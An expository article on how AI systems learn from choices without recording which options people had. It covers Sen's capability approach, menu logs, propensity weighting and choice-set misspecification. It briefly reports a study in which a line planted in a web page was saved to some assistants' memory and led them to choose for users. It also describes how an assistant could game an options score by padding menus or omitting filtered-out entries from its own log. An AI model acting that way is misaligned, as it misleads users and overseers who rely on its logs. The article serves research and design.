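# Training signals that tell AI systems which options people had

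## Why a record of choices does not show what people could have chosen

Many AI systems learn what people want from what people choose. Video services base their suggestions on the clips viewers finish, online shops base theirs on what customers buy, and chatbot developers adjust their systems towards the answers that human raters prefer. The data or scores that a system uses to adjust its behaviour are called its training signal. A training signal made of choices records the option each person took, but usually not which options were unavailable to them. The data are the same whether someone never goes to an evening class because they dislike classes or because there are none where they live.

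Developers can supply part of the missing information by logging the options a system offered, giving some people extra options at random, asking people what they wanted but lacked, or penalising a system whose actions reduce people's options. One reason to want this information is to better predict what people will click next. Another comes from the capability approach, a school of thought in economics and philosophy founded by Amartya Sen. It judges how well people fare by what they are really able to do and be.

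### Fasting and starving

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, defined a functioning as an achievement, something a person does or is, and a capability as the ability to achieve it. For example, being well nourished is a functioning, and the real freedom to be well nourished is a capability, which a person has whether or not she uses it.

Sen gives the example of two starving people who are equally undernourished, so their functionings match in that respect. One is very poor and has no alternative, while the other is religious and could eat but has chosen to fast. An account of their lives that covers only nourishment leaves out this difference, which most people would want to know first.

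Sen made the same point with the example of a person who can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Suppose B, C and D then become unavailable. She still has the life she would have chosen anyway, but Sen thought it reasonable to say that her standard of living has fallen a little because she has lost freedom. But he still considered it right "to a great extent" to judge living standards by functionings, and he gave capabilities a further role.

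*Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) describes how standard consumer theory values a budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods that a consumer can afford. The theory values the whole set by the one bundle the consumer buys, so it would count the consumer as exactly as well off if every other bundle vanished. A learning system that sees only choices also misses this loss. If a person picks A from A, B, C and D, the system's data would be the same if B, C and D had not been available.

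Sen suggested describing functionings more fully, rather than adding freedom as a separate item, so that choosing A when B is available and choosing A when B is not available count as different "refined" functionings. A log can make the same distinction if it includes an availability record, which is data on the options a person had, kept alongside data on what the person chose.

### What clicks, purchases and ratings record

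Many systems learn from clicks, purchases and ratings. Clicks and purchases are things people did, and a rating normally reports on a film or a meal that the person has already had, so all three belong on the functioning side of Sen's distinction. Islam (2026) notes in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* that recommender systems, the software that ranks videos, products or posts for each user, typically infer preferences from clicks and similar behaviour. Islam adds that learning directly from such data misses what users really prefer, partly because people click more on items near the top of the list.

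Clicks, views and watch time exist only for items that the system showed, so a missing click need not mean dislike. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) expresses this using the propensity, the probability that the system would have shown a given item to a given user. Training on the raw log amounts to setting every propensity to 1, as though every user had seen every item. *PUID* (2026) describes a further problem with ratings. Whether people rate something often depends on how much they like it, so the average of the existing ratings can be far from the average that everyone would have given.

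These works on recommendation treat the missing information as a way to improve recommendations, and they are not about people's freedom. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing AI tools in sexual and reproductive health, starts from capabilities and makes a related criticism. It rejects usage statistics as the measure of such a tool and evaluates what the tool's users are able to do and be.

### Two towns with the same log

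Suppose 100 people in each of two towns use the same AI assistant, and 10 in each town enrol in an evening class. In the open town, all 100 could have enrolled. In the restricted town, only 20 could have, because the other 80 work night shifts or have no way to get there. The assistant's log shows 10 enrolments and 90 blanks for each town.

Take-up, the share of people who use an option once they have it, is 10% in the open town (10 of 100 people) and 50% in the restricted town (10 of 20). An assistant that learns from the log will conclude that evening classes appeal to one person in ten in both towns. For people in the restricted town who had the choice, that figure is too low by a factor of five. The log contains no evidence about what the other 80 would have done if they had been offered the classes.

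The trouble is that one number has to stand in for two. The enrolment rate equals the share of people who could enrol multiplied by take-up among them:

0.10 = availability × take-up

An enrolment rate of 10% is consistent with availability of 100% and take-up of 10%, or availability of 20% and take-up of 50%. Availability could be as low as 10%, in which case everybody who could enrol did. Adding users reduces the sampling error in the enrolment rate, from about 3 percentage points with 100 users to about 0.03 with a million, but the assistant's developer still can't tell where take-up lies between 10% and 100%.

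Econometricians have studied this problem, which they call unobserved choice sets, for decades. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes two extremes. If a person could choose any feasible option, her choice shows that she prefers it to all the others, but if she had only one option, it shows nothing about her preferences. Most real choices fall between these extremes and depend on both the person's preferences and the options she had.

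One study examined households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a repair bill that the household agrees to pay itself. The researchers knew which deductibles existed but not which ones each household had chosen from, so they assumed only a minimum number. More than three in four households made choices that fit the model only if some deductibles had been missing from their options. Once the model allowed for limited options, low aversion to risk was enough to explain the data, whereas some earlier insurance research had reported aversion so high that it seemed implausible. A strong aversion to risk inferred from purchase records may therefore partly reflect a short list of options. The analysis cannot show why the list was short. Insurers may have quoted some households fewer deductibles, or households may have ruled some out because they could not afford them.

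*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives two ways to address this problem: stronger assumptions about how people come to have their options and preferences, or richer data. Assumptions can help when a log follows the same people over time. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) proves that three or more choices per person can be enough to recover the sets of options people had, if each person's set does not change and certain other conditions hold.

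Records of repeated choices can distinguish the two towns in some cases but not others. Suppose the class runs for three terms and everyone who can enrol decides afresh each term. In the open town, each of 100 people enrols with a probability of 10% per term, so about 27 different people will attend at least once. In the restricted town, the same 20 people each enrol with a probability of 50% per term, so only 17 or 18 different people will attend. But if the open town has 20 enthusiasts who each enrol half the time and 80 residents who could enrol but never want to, its log will look exactly like the restricted town's. The proof excludes this case by assuming that a person's successive choices are independent of each other once one knows her options and observed characteristics. A lasting enthusiasm that nobody recorded violates that assumption.

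Guessing wrongly which options a person had can be worse than leaving the question open. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines, a robot that is wrong about a person's options learns the opposite of what the person wants.

### Five questions about an option

University library records have the same problem. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias, 2026) reviews what is known about ebooks that nobody opens. In figures that Yılmaz and Ünal collected at Hacettepe University in Turkey, readers had access to 35,624 titles before the library decided which to buy. Of these, 2,462 had some recorded use and 33,162 had none. Every title was available, so lack of access cannot explain the unused titles as it does the missing choices in the restricted town. But the absence of recorded use reflects a preference only if readers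 noticed a title and passed it over. The catalogue may never have displayed the title to anyone, or readers may have overlooked it on the screen or read it through a channel that the library does not measure.

A librarian who drops the 33,162 unused titles treats every one of them as rejected. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias found no study that separates the possible reasons a title went unused, and no standard library statistic that records when a title appears in front of a reader. The two ran a structured search without the double screening of a full systematic review, and they say only that they did not find such a study or statistic. They describe the usage rate as a chain of probabilities: that the system shows a title, that a reader who is shown it notices it, that a reader who notices it selects it, and that a reader who selects it uses it. These probabilities multiply together, as in the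 two-town example but with more factors, and counting uses more carefully does not separate them.

For options in general the chain needs a link at the start, since many options do not exist for everyone, and another for people who see an option and cannot use it. Someone who designs an availability record therefore has five questions to keep apart:

1. Did the option exist?
2. Did anyone offer it to the person?
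3. Did the person notice it?
4. Could the person have used it?
5. Did the person want it?

When someone else presents people with their options, the options offered can differ from the ones that exist. The option set is everything a person could do or obtain in a situation, while the menu is what a system presented on one occasion. Barseghyan and colleagues mention English hospital patients, whose referring doctor offers them certain hospitals. A researcher who sees only which hospital the patient went to can't tell which others the doctor offered and which the doctor left off the menu. A menu can also include options the person doesn't have, as when an assistant lists a class that filled up last week.

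It is hard to record which options a person noticed. Someone buying a personal computer is certainly unaware of some of the models on sale, and sales records don't show which ones she knew about. Position alone makes a large difference. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a study by Broadbent of roughly 21,000 printed books, in which books at eye level were used inside the library about 2.3 times as often as books on the bottom shelf. They warn against applying this result to ebooks without new evidence. The result does suggest that not choosing an option one was shown is weak evidence of disliking it. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) similarly argues that users of recommender systems may still be interested in items they saw and skipped.

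The capability approach has most to add on whether people are able to use an option. In Sen's example, two people own identical bicycles but one of them is disabled, so they differ in their ability to move about. Later writers use the term conversion factors for the conditions that let a person turn a resource into a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, sort these into personal factors such as reading skills, social factors such as gender roles, and environmental factors such as climate. They imagine a law that requires all children to stay in school until eighteen. The law may fail to widen what girls can do where neighbours look unkindly on educated girls or the school is hard to reach, even though a log of offers would show a school place for every child.

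Of the five, only wanting concerns preference, and people are tempted to infer it directly from a raw choice log. Even when someone honestly says they didn't want an option, that answer needs careful interpretation, because people may stop wanting what they believe they cannot have.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A person may want a class that nobody offers, or find one that the assistant never mentioned. If a record has only a single field marked "available", its builder has to pick one question for that field to answer and leave out the others.

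### A formal model of what a person could do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned the capability approach into notation for people who build AI systems, starting from Sen's own. For one person, the model has these parts:

- x, the resources the person draws on, chosen from X, the set of all resource bundles within practical reach. Information counts as a resource, including the knowledge that a job is open.
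- c, the person's characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read English.
- s, the conditions of the society, including roads, libraries and social norms. London and Heidari added this to Sen's version.
- f, a pattern of use, which is a way of turning resources into functionings, chosen from F, the set of patterns open to the person.

Together these yield a bundle of functionings, b = f(x; s, c). The set of everything attainable is then

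Q = { b in B : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F }

where B contains the bundles that matter to some plausible plan of life. At the moment of choice the person can pick x and f. She cannot pick c or s, although over the years she may learn a language or move house.

Their example is an older woman who might read library books. Reading is in her Q if she can get to a library, can see, has learned to read, and lives where libraries exist and no norm keeps her out. If any of these conditions fails, reading is not in her Q. The library's lending record is the same whichever condition fails, and it would also be the same if she could read library books but preferred the radio. The model also clarifies which unnoticed options a person has. Because information is part of x, a class that a person has no way to hear about is outside her Q, but one she could have discovered by asking may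 be in it.

London and Heidari assess freedom before the person chooses and state that their criteria do not apply afterwards. A choice log contains only what happened afterwards: the b the person chose on each occasion, without the rest of Q. London and Heidari also do not measure freedom simply by the size of Q, since a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone enlarges Q in a way that may not matter to that person's life.

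London and Heidari meant their model as a shared vocabulary for specialists in AI and in ethics. They write that it is not currently intended for automated compliance, in which a system would check itself against a programmed formula for Q, and that they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties in any attempt. The practical obstacle is that the definition of Q covers every resource bundle and every pattern of use open to a person, and no deployed system has such a list.

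In a simulation, the list of people's options does exist, because the modeller writes it. In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) propose a simulation of homelessness policy that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Possible actions represent capabilities, impossible actions represent capabilities the person is deprived of, and realised actions represent functionings. The researchers say that computational models of decision-making usually overlook what people could and could not have done. A system that serves real people has to get this information from a source other than the modeller.

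### Four signals and the questions they can answer

None of the four signals recovers the whole of Q. Logging comes from recommender systems, where it is used to improve accuracy, and it records only the menu, which may be far smaller than the option set. Random widening and direct questions cover options outside the menu, but an experiment measures take-up for a group, not what each member wanted. Penalties act on the system's conduct and can protect people's options only if there is already a way to measure those options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that two earlier measures of this type count what an AI agent's actions foreclose from the agent's own perspective, which is not the same as human capability. The table has no separate row for noticing, because a log of what appeared on a screen gives only an upper limit on what anyone noticed.

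| Signal | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Logging the options a system offered | Did the system offer it? |
| Randomly giving some people more options | Once people have it, how many can and do use it? |
| Asking people what they wanted but lacked | Did the person want it, and what stood in the way? |
| Penalising a system that reduces people's options | Does the option still exist after the system has acted? |

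## Logging the options a system offered

A menu log records which options a system presented on each occasion and what the person did next. It is usually the easiest of the four signals to collect, because the system has already determined which options to present and its developer only has to save that list. A learner can use the log to distinguish options that people turned down from options they were never shown.

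### What to record

Suppose someone asks an assistant for something to do on Tuesday evenings. The assistant finds 40 activities nearby, drops 35 of them and lists the other five. The user looks at the first three and closes the app. A record of choices would contain nothing about this visit, whereas a full menu log would look like this:

| Field | Entry for this visit | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
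| Options presented, in order | Pottery, choir, Spanish, swimming, chess | Gives the alternatives to whatever the user chose, and their positions |
| Propensity of each option | Pottery 0.60, choir 0.10, and so on | Corrects for the system showing some options more often than others |
| Visible on screen | The first three, for 40 seconds | Keeps swimming and chess from counting as rejected |
| Filtered out beforehand, with the reason | 30 already full, 5 cut for brevity | Separates options the user lacked from options the system withheld |
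| Choice, including no choice | None | Keeps the visits that ended in nothing |

Existing recommender datasets show that most of these fields are practical to collect. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, describes four public datasets that store the whole list of items a system showed on one occasion. Two of them mark a visit without a choice with an empty entry or a special code, and the other two label every item on the list with the user's response. One dataset also stores each item's position on the screen. In at least two of the datasets the survey covers, most lists led to no interaction, so a developer who keeps only the visits that ended in a click discards most of the lists.

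Propensities are less common, but *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) released about 26 million rows from an online fashion shop that include them. Each row gives the true probability that the shop's software would show that item in that position.

Developers often discard the list of options that a system filtered out. A large recommender retrieves many candidates, scores them, and shows the few that fit on the screen. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a paper about the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, describes how such systems normally throw away the items they scored but never showed. The Taobao method keeps the high-scoring ones and recommends them later. Its purpose is commercial, but it shows that a very large system can store items it didn't show. A developer short of storage could keep the list of unshown items for a random sample of visits.

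### How a learner uses the menu

The standard way to learn from a choice is to assume that people usually, though not always, pick what they value most. If C is the menu and v(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability that she chooses c is

P(c | C) = exp(β·v(c)) / Σ exp(β·v(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

The number β sets how reliably people pick the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best one. The denominator is a sum over the options on the menu, which can include "none of these" with a value of its own. A learner with the wrong menu will therefore get the wrong probability even if the rest of the model is right.

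Freedman, Shah and Dragan illustrate this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* with a robot that watches someone shop. The supermarket stocks two packets of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain one that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it.

To put numbers on the example, let β = 1 and suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the shopper values the flashy packet at 1 more than the plain one, or she values it at 1 less. If the robot wrongly assumes that she considered both packets, the probability that she buys the flashy one is

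- e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 if she likes flashy packaging
- e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27 if she dislikes it

After one purchase, the robot's belief that she likes flashy packaging therefore rises from 50% to 73%. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after five purchases the odds are 148 to 1 and the belief is above 99%.

If the robot has the true menu, which contained only one packet, the probability of buying that packet is 1 whatever the shopper likes, so the purchase is no evidence either way. The robot's belief stays at 50% however many purchases it sees. A robot with the wrong menu becomes more certain with each purchase, even though the purchases give it no evidence about what the shopper likes.

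### Experiments with wrong menus

The peanut example illustrates choice set misspecification, in which a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan named the problem, presented the idea at a workshop in 2020 and released their paper in 2021. Their experiments used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her. A simulated robot then inferred from this route how much she minded lava and long journeys, and planned its own route.

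In each trial, the robot was wrong about which routes the person could have demonstrated. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes and ran 24 trials of each. They scored routes by the person's true values and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's route scored than the one it would have planned with the right set of options. Negative regret means the error happened to improve the route.

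| What the robot assumed | Could the person really choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the error often did not shift the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. The mean in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In that class, the route the person demonstrated can be the worst of all the routes the robot thinks she had. Suppose she has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that she prefers longer routes with more lava.

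The paper also proves that such errors cancel out if the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and mistaking set X for set Y is exactly as likely as mistaking Y for X. The robot then gains from the second mistake whatever it loses from the first, so the expected regret is zero.

Deployed systems are unlikely to meet either condition. A learner that trains on raw clicks treats everything in the catalogue as available, so its errors are mostly in the same direction. The shopper might well have bought the plain packet if she had noticed it.

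Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest that designers who are unsure which options people had should assume a larger set, since assuming too many was harmless on average when the best option was actually available. This advice is risky for anyone interested in people's freedom, because the people who matter most here are those who lacked the best option, and for them the same error produced positive mean regret. The peanut case is an example. The results come from toy grids with mostly random option sets, so they show which errors can be dangerous but not how common those errors are in real products.

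Later work has mostly studied wrong models of people in general. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. In its experiments, however, the inferred values consistently improved as the model came closer to how people really behave, which gives some reason to expect an incomplete menu log to be better than none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a result by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes people always pick the best option can't tolerate any error in that assumption, while the exponential formula above tolerates a fair range of errors. That range doesn't cover every error, since the robot in the supermarket used the exponential formula.

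### Weighting by inverse propensity

A logged menu records the alternatives a person had on one occasion. It does not correct for the system offering some options far more often than others, or mainly to certain people. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each recorded choice by 1 divided by the propensity of the chosen option, which is the probability that the system would offer it to that person.

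For example, suppose an assistant's software starts with a guess that choirs appeal mostly to older people, so it suggests a choir to 90% of older users and 10% of younger ones.

| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received the suggestion | 900 | 100 |
| Joined a choir | 90 | 40 |
| Weight of each joiner | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Estimated joiners if everyone had received it | 100 | 400 |

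The raw counts seem to confirm the guess, because 90 of the 130 joiners were older. But the weighted counts show that younger users are four times as likely to join a choir when the assistant suggests it. A learner without propensities would keep suggesting choirs to older users, who are less interested, and each month's log would seem to support that choice.

The same method can estimate how a different system would have done. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives the general weight as the probability that the new system would show the option divided by the probability that the old one did. It also describes two ways the method fails. First, the weights become unstable when the old probability is tiny. At a propensity of 0.001, one joiner counts as a thousand people, and a second joiner would double the estimate. Engineers often cap the weights, which steadies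 the estimate but adds some bias. Second, when the old system rarely or never showed an option to some group, the log has little or no data on how that group responds to it.

Weighting corrects only for the system's decisions about what to show, so a younger user who was shown the choir suggestion and overlooked it still counts as having declined.

### What news logs contain

News publishers have some of the most detailed public menu logs. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 38 million records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, covering about 1.1 million readers over six weeks in 2023. Each record lists the articles in view during a visit and the ones the reader clicked, along with the time spent, how far the reader scrolled and the type of device. Before releasing the data, the researchers shuffled the order of the articles so that models could not learn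 from position, but this also prevents anyone outside the newspaper from working out how much position mattered. An availability record would be better if it kept the order and corrected for its effect.

Even a careful log may cover only part of what people saw. Park (*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, 2026) audited six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. When the app had logged a list of recommendations for the day, that list contained the article the user clicked only 11.29% of the time. This was above the 9.13% expected by chance from the pool of articles available that day, but the recommendations still accounted for a small part of the reading. Many clicks came through headline modules, search, notifications and other parts of the app.

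Park adds that the lists show which articles the app had available to recommend, but do not confirm that an article appeared on the user's screen. The log also could not show whether a click came before or after a recommendation made the same day. A learner that used these lists as the menu would have the wrong alternatives for most clicks. Developers can fix this by logging a menu for every part of an app where people can choose, and by recording with each click how the user reached the article.

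Even a complete log would reflect the recommender's earlier estimates of each item's appeal. Jung and An (2026) explain in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* that these estimates affect whether an item was shown, where it was shown and who saw it. An item's click rate therefore mixes its appeal with how favourably the system displayed it, as in the choir example. They contrast such logs with the archive of the news site Upworthy, which randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks between two of those headlines reflects the wording alone. They warn that a model trained on a recommender's log may instead learn which items the recommender selected.

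Many datasets don't record the options people were shown. *LoopMemGR* (2026) notes that public datasets of the Amazon type record what users interacted with but not what the site showed them. It therefore trains a second recommender, generates the lists that this recommender would have shown, and marks an item as skipped if the user's next interaction was with something else. This may be good enough for its purpose, which is testing a recommender. But it would be a serious mistake to treat the generated lists as a record of what was available, because users may never have seen many of the "skipped" items.

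### Options that an assistant drops first

Someone browsing a shopping site can usually scroll for more options, but someone who asks an AI assistant for a flat may get five addresses and no way to see more. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models shopping through such an assistant. The retailer decides which products the AI can consider, the AI decides which of them the customer sees, and the customer chooses from those. If only the last step were logged, all three decisions would look like the customer's.

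In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) measured how much can be lost at the middle step. Lo wrote 150 imaginary renters' requests for New York. For each request, three language models had to recommend five flats from 120 real listings, 40 of which met the renter's requirements. Only 1.8% of the recommendations broke a stated requirement. But for 39% of the recommended flats, the same pool contained another that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper.

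A renter might take a flat at $3,500 because it is the best of the five the assistant offered, although the assistant had also read a listing for a better one at $2,600. A learner that sees a log of only the five flats would infer that the renter is willing to pay $3,500. If the log also includes the 120 candidates, the developer can see that the assistant dropped the cheaper flat and the renter never had the chance to refuse it.

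The 39% figure ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% when Lo changed the size and make-up of the pool. The comparison also left out floor area, so some of the "worse" flats may have been larger. The listings came from the expensive end of the market, and the tests gave models a fixed list directly instead of using commercial housing products. The effect of a longer list is clearer. When every candidate met the requirements, the cheapest appeared in 93.7% of answers with ten candidates and 53.5% with eighty, so a log of an assistant's answers leaves out more when the assistant reads more listings.

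Some assistants choose for the user. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts, and had AI agents pick the same number from the same catalogue. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose items that were far more popular than those people chose for themselves. An agent with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations avoided this, but picked from a narrower range of topics than the first agent. A system trained on these picks as if the person had made them would learn the agent's habits instead of the person's taste. The log should therefore record whether the person or an agent made each choice.

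Assistants can also leave out information a person needs to choose. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. Other AI models graded the answers. When the memory included a preference for short, simple answers, the share of answers that left out something critical at least tripled in every model. It rose from 16% to 64% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most affected, and from 4% to 12% in GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. Between 78% and 96% of those incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

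Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With a neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. Cahyono then planted a line in a web page that an assistant summarising the page might save to memory as the user's wish for short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line every time, then picked for the user in 80% and 95% of these decisions, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it, GPT-6 Luna saved it in only 13% of trials, and neither picked for the user after reading the page. Because models differ so much, developers have to test the one they use.

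The answers alone cannot show how such an assistant chooses. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) presents an economic model in which a user asks an AI for the best option from a menu S. The AI may read the menu as something else, I(S), and recommend its favourite from that. The user cannot see I(S), which may lack some of the options in S or include options from outside it. Kops and Tsakas prove that several different preferences can fit the same recommendations, so all of an assistant's answers so far may match what the user would want even if the assistant ranks other options quite differently.

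These are reasons to log two menus, the candidates that the assistant considered and the options that it presented. The first menu would record I(S), which removes much of the guesswork. One of Cahyono's remedies would also produce part of such a log. The model first lists the points that the user must know, without using the stored profile, and then writes the answer to suit the user. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than a plain instruction not to leave things out. A developer who keeps the list can compare it with the answer to find what the model left out because of the profile.

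### Options that people overlooked or could not use

People may not notice an option even when it is on the screen. In *RecGaze*, de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 87 people as they chose films from a page laid out like Netflix. Each page held 150 films but showed only 15 before the user scrolled, and people's gaze concentrated towards the top and left. Participants could leave without choosing, and did so on 238 of 3,477 pages (7%). This rose to 12% when the task was to find something in their favourite genre. A log without a "no choice" entry would omit these cases, in which people looked and found nothing they wanted.

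A learner can use gaze data to estimate the probability that someone noticed an option in a given position. Suppose the robot in the supermarket assumes a 50% chance that the shopper looks along the whole shelf and a 50% chance that she only ever sees the flashy packet. Its belief that she likes flashy packaging then never goes above 59%, and it has fallen back to 55% after five purchases, because a long run of identical purchases begins to suggest that she can't see the other packet. Accounting for uncertainty about which options a person saw prevents most of the false confidence and requires only one extra number per option from the developer.

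That number depends on the setting. Most participants in the eye-tracking study were under 40, and all of them sat at a desk with a large monitor. In the study by Matz and colleagues, the order of the catalogue barely affected how popular or varied people's choices were, perhaps because they had to find at least ten items and so browsed widely. A developer should measure what people notice in the product itself, in a small study with volunteers, before relying on figures from elsewhere.

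An option can also be useless to the person who sees it. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI assistants for places to eat and drink in two areas of Bali and checked the answers against a list of all 4,776 venues there. The assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. A menu log would list those venues as options the user had. Checking the logged options against an up-to-date outside source catches some of these errors, and so does logging what happens after the choice, such as a failed booking. Neither would reveal that a café has steps and the user has a wheelchair, which usually only the user can report.

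### Options with no chance of appearing

If a system never shows an option, its log contains no choices about that option to learn from. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that weighting cannot evaluate an option whose propensity was zero. In the extreme case, a system has no randomness and always gives the same list in the same situation. Every propensity in its log is 1 or 0, so weighting cannot correct the log.

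*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes between options a system withheld from some people and options it withheld from everyone. If older users saw the choir and younger users never did, a learner can estimate younger users' interest from that of older users. This calls for caution, because the learner substitutes the preferences of people who had the option for those of people who were denied it. If nobody saw the choir, the learner has nothing to extrapolate from, and methods designed for the first case do not work. University libraries have this second problem with new ebooks, as *Retrievable but Unencountered* points out. Software that recommends titles by past use will not recommend one with no history until some reader finds it another way.

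One remedy is to give every acceptable option some small chance of appearing. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out how small that chance can be. Showing an option is certain to make the estimate more accurate than never showing it if its propensity is above

1 / (μ × (m + 1))

where μ is the option's average reward, such as its click rate, and m is the expected number of visits of that type. For an option that 5% of people would click, and 10,000 visits, the threshold is about 0.2%. This comes to about 20 showings and one expected click. Below the threshold the option may still be worth showing, but the developer has to do the full calculation.

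In the Taobao work, adding randomly selected unfamiliar items changed total video views by −0.17%, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the objection, which commercial developers may raise, that random options annoy users. The added items also brought no significant gain in the discovery of new content, so they failed as a way to increase discovery, but they still produced the data a developer needs for an availability record. Some options should keep a zero chance of being shown, for instance because they are dangerous or illegal, and the log will record these only in its filtered-out field.

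Assistants that write free text add a difficulty, because no part of the software sets a probability for mentioning each café. A developer can estimate this probability by running the same request many times and counting how often the café is mentioned. Pitenin found that the answers changed considerably from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Even after 20 runs without a mention, the true probability could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

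### Who writes the log and who can read it

A system normally writes the menu log that is used to help judge it. If developers reward an assistant for offering people more options, it can score well by padding its menus with options nobody could want, or by omitting entries from the filtered-out field. This can happen without bad intent, because training favours whatever raises the score. A partial remedy is to have separate software record the candidates and the menu as they pass through, so that the log does not depend on the assistant's own account.

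Outside audits can check the log against a list of options that the system did not write, such as Pitenin's census of venues. Across 2,208 answers, the four assistants never mentioned 85.6% of the venues, including 72.6% of those with at least fifty ratings. A log of the assistants' answers would not show these omissions. The exact percentage depends on the 96 questions in the audit. The paper discloses that Norly, which paid for the study, has a commercial interest in the subject. Audits of this type can be inexpensive; Lo's 9,945 model calls cost $57.01.

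Detailed logs also intrude on people's privacy, because a record of everything a person saw, looked at and passed over reveals more than a list of purchases. The filtered-out field can be even more intrusive, since its reasons may include what the system has inferred about the person. In Cahyono's tests, the models wrote notes about users being anxious or struggling with numbers. If a log gave such a note as the reason for dropping an option, the note would be copied into a second database.

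Kruse and colleagues replaced each reader's identity with a code scrambled using a one-time random value, to make it hard to link the records to the newspaper's own system. But the data include some readers' age and gender, and a long reading history may identify a person without a name. In Park's audit, only authorised staff of the platform could open the raw logs, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

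Developers can reduce the risk by deleting raw logs after a short time, storing a code in place of a written reason, and keeping only totals where totals are enough. The Upworthy archive records how often the site showed each headline and how often people clicked it, but nothing about individual readers. These totals are enough to compare two headlines or to estimate take-up in a large group, but they cannot show that one person never received an option that everyone around her had.

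## Widening the answers that human raters choose between

Chatbot developers already record the options people choose between, which many shopping and video logs leave out. To learn which answers people prefer, a developer typically has a language model write two to four answers to the same prompt and asks a person, called a rater, to pick the best. The developer stores the rejected answers with the chosen one and trains the model to write more answers like the ones raters chose.

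Raters can only choose among the answers a model wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four answers and all are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and her choice will be recorded as a preference for secular comfort. Even a complete record of the four answers would not help, because it would not include the kind of answer she wanted.

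### Comparing people's choices with models' answers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how well models' answers cover what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each.

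For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and accept social change.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

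Meta's Llama 3.3 drafted the answers. The researchers selected three by hand for each prompt, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced. The fourth was Llama's default answer, written without any instruction about values.

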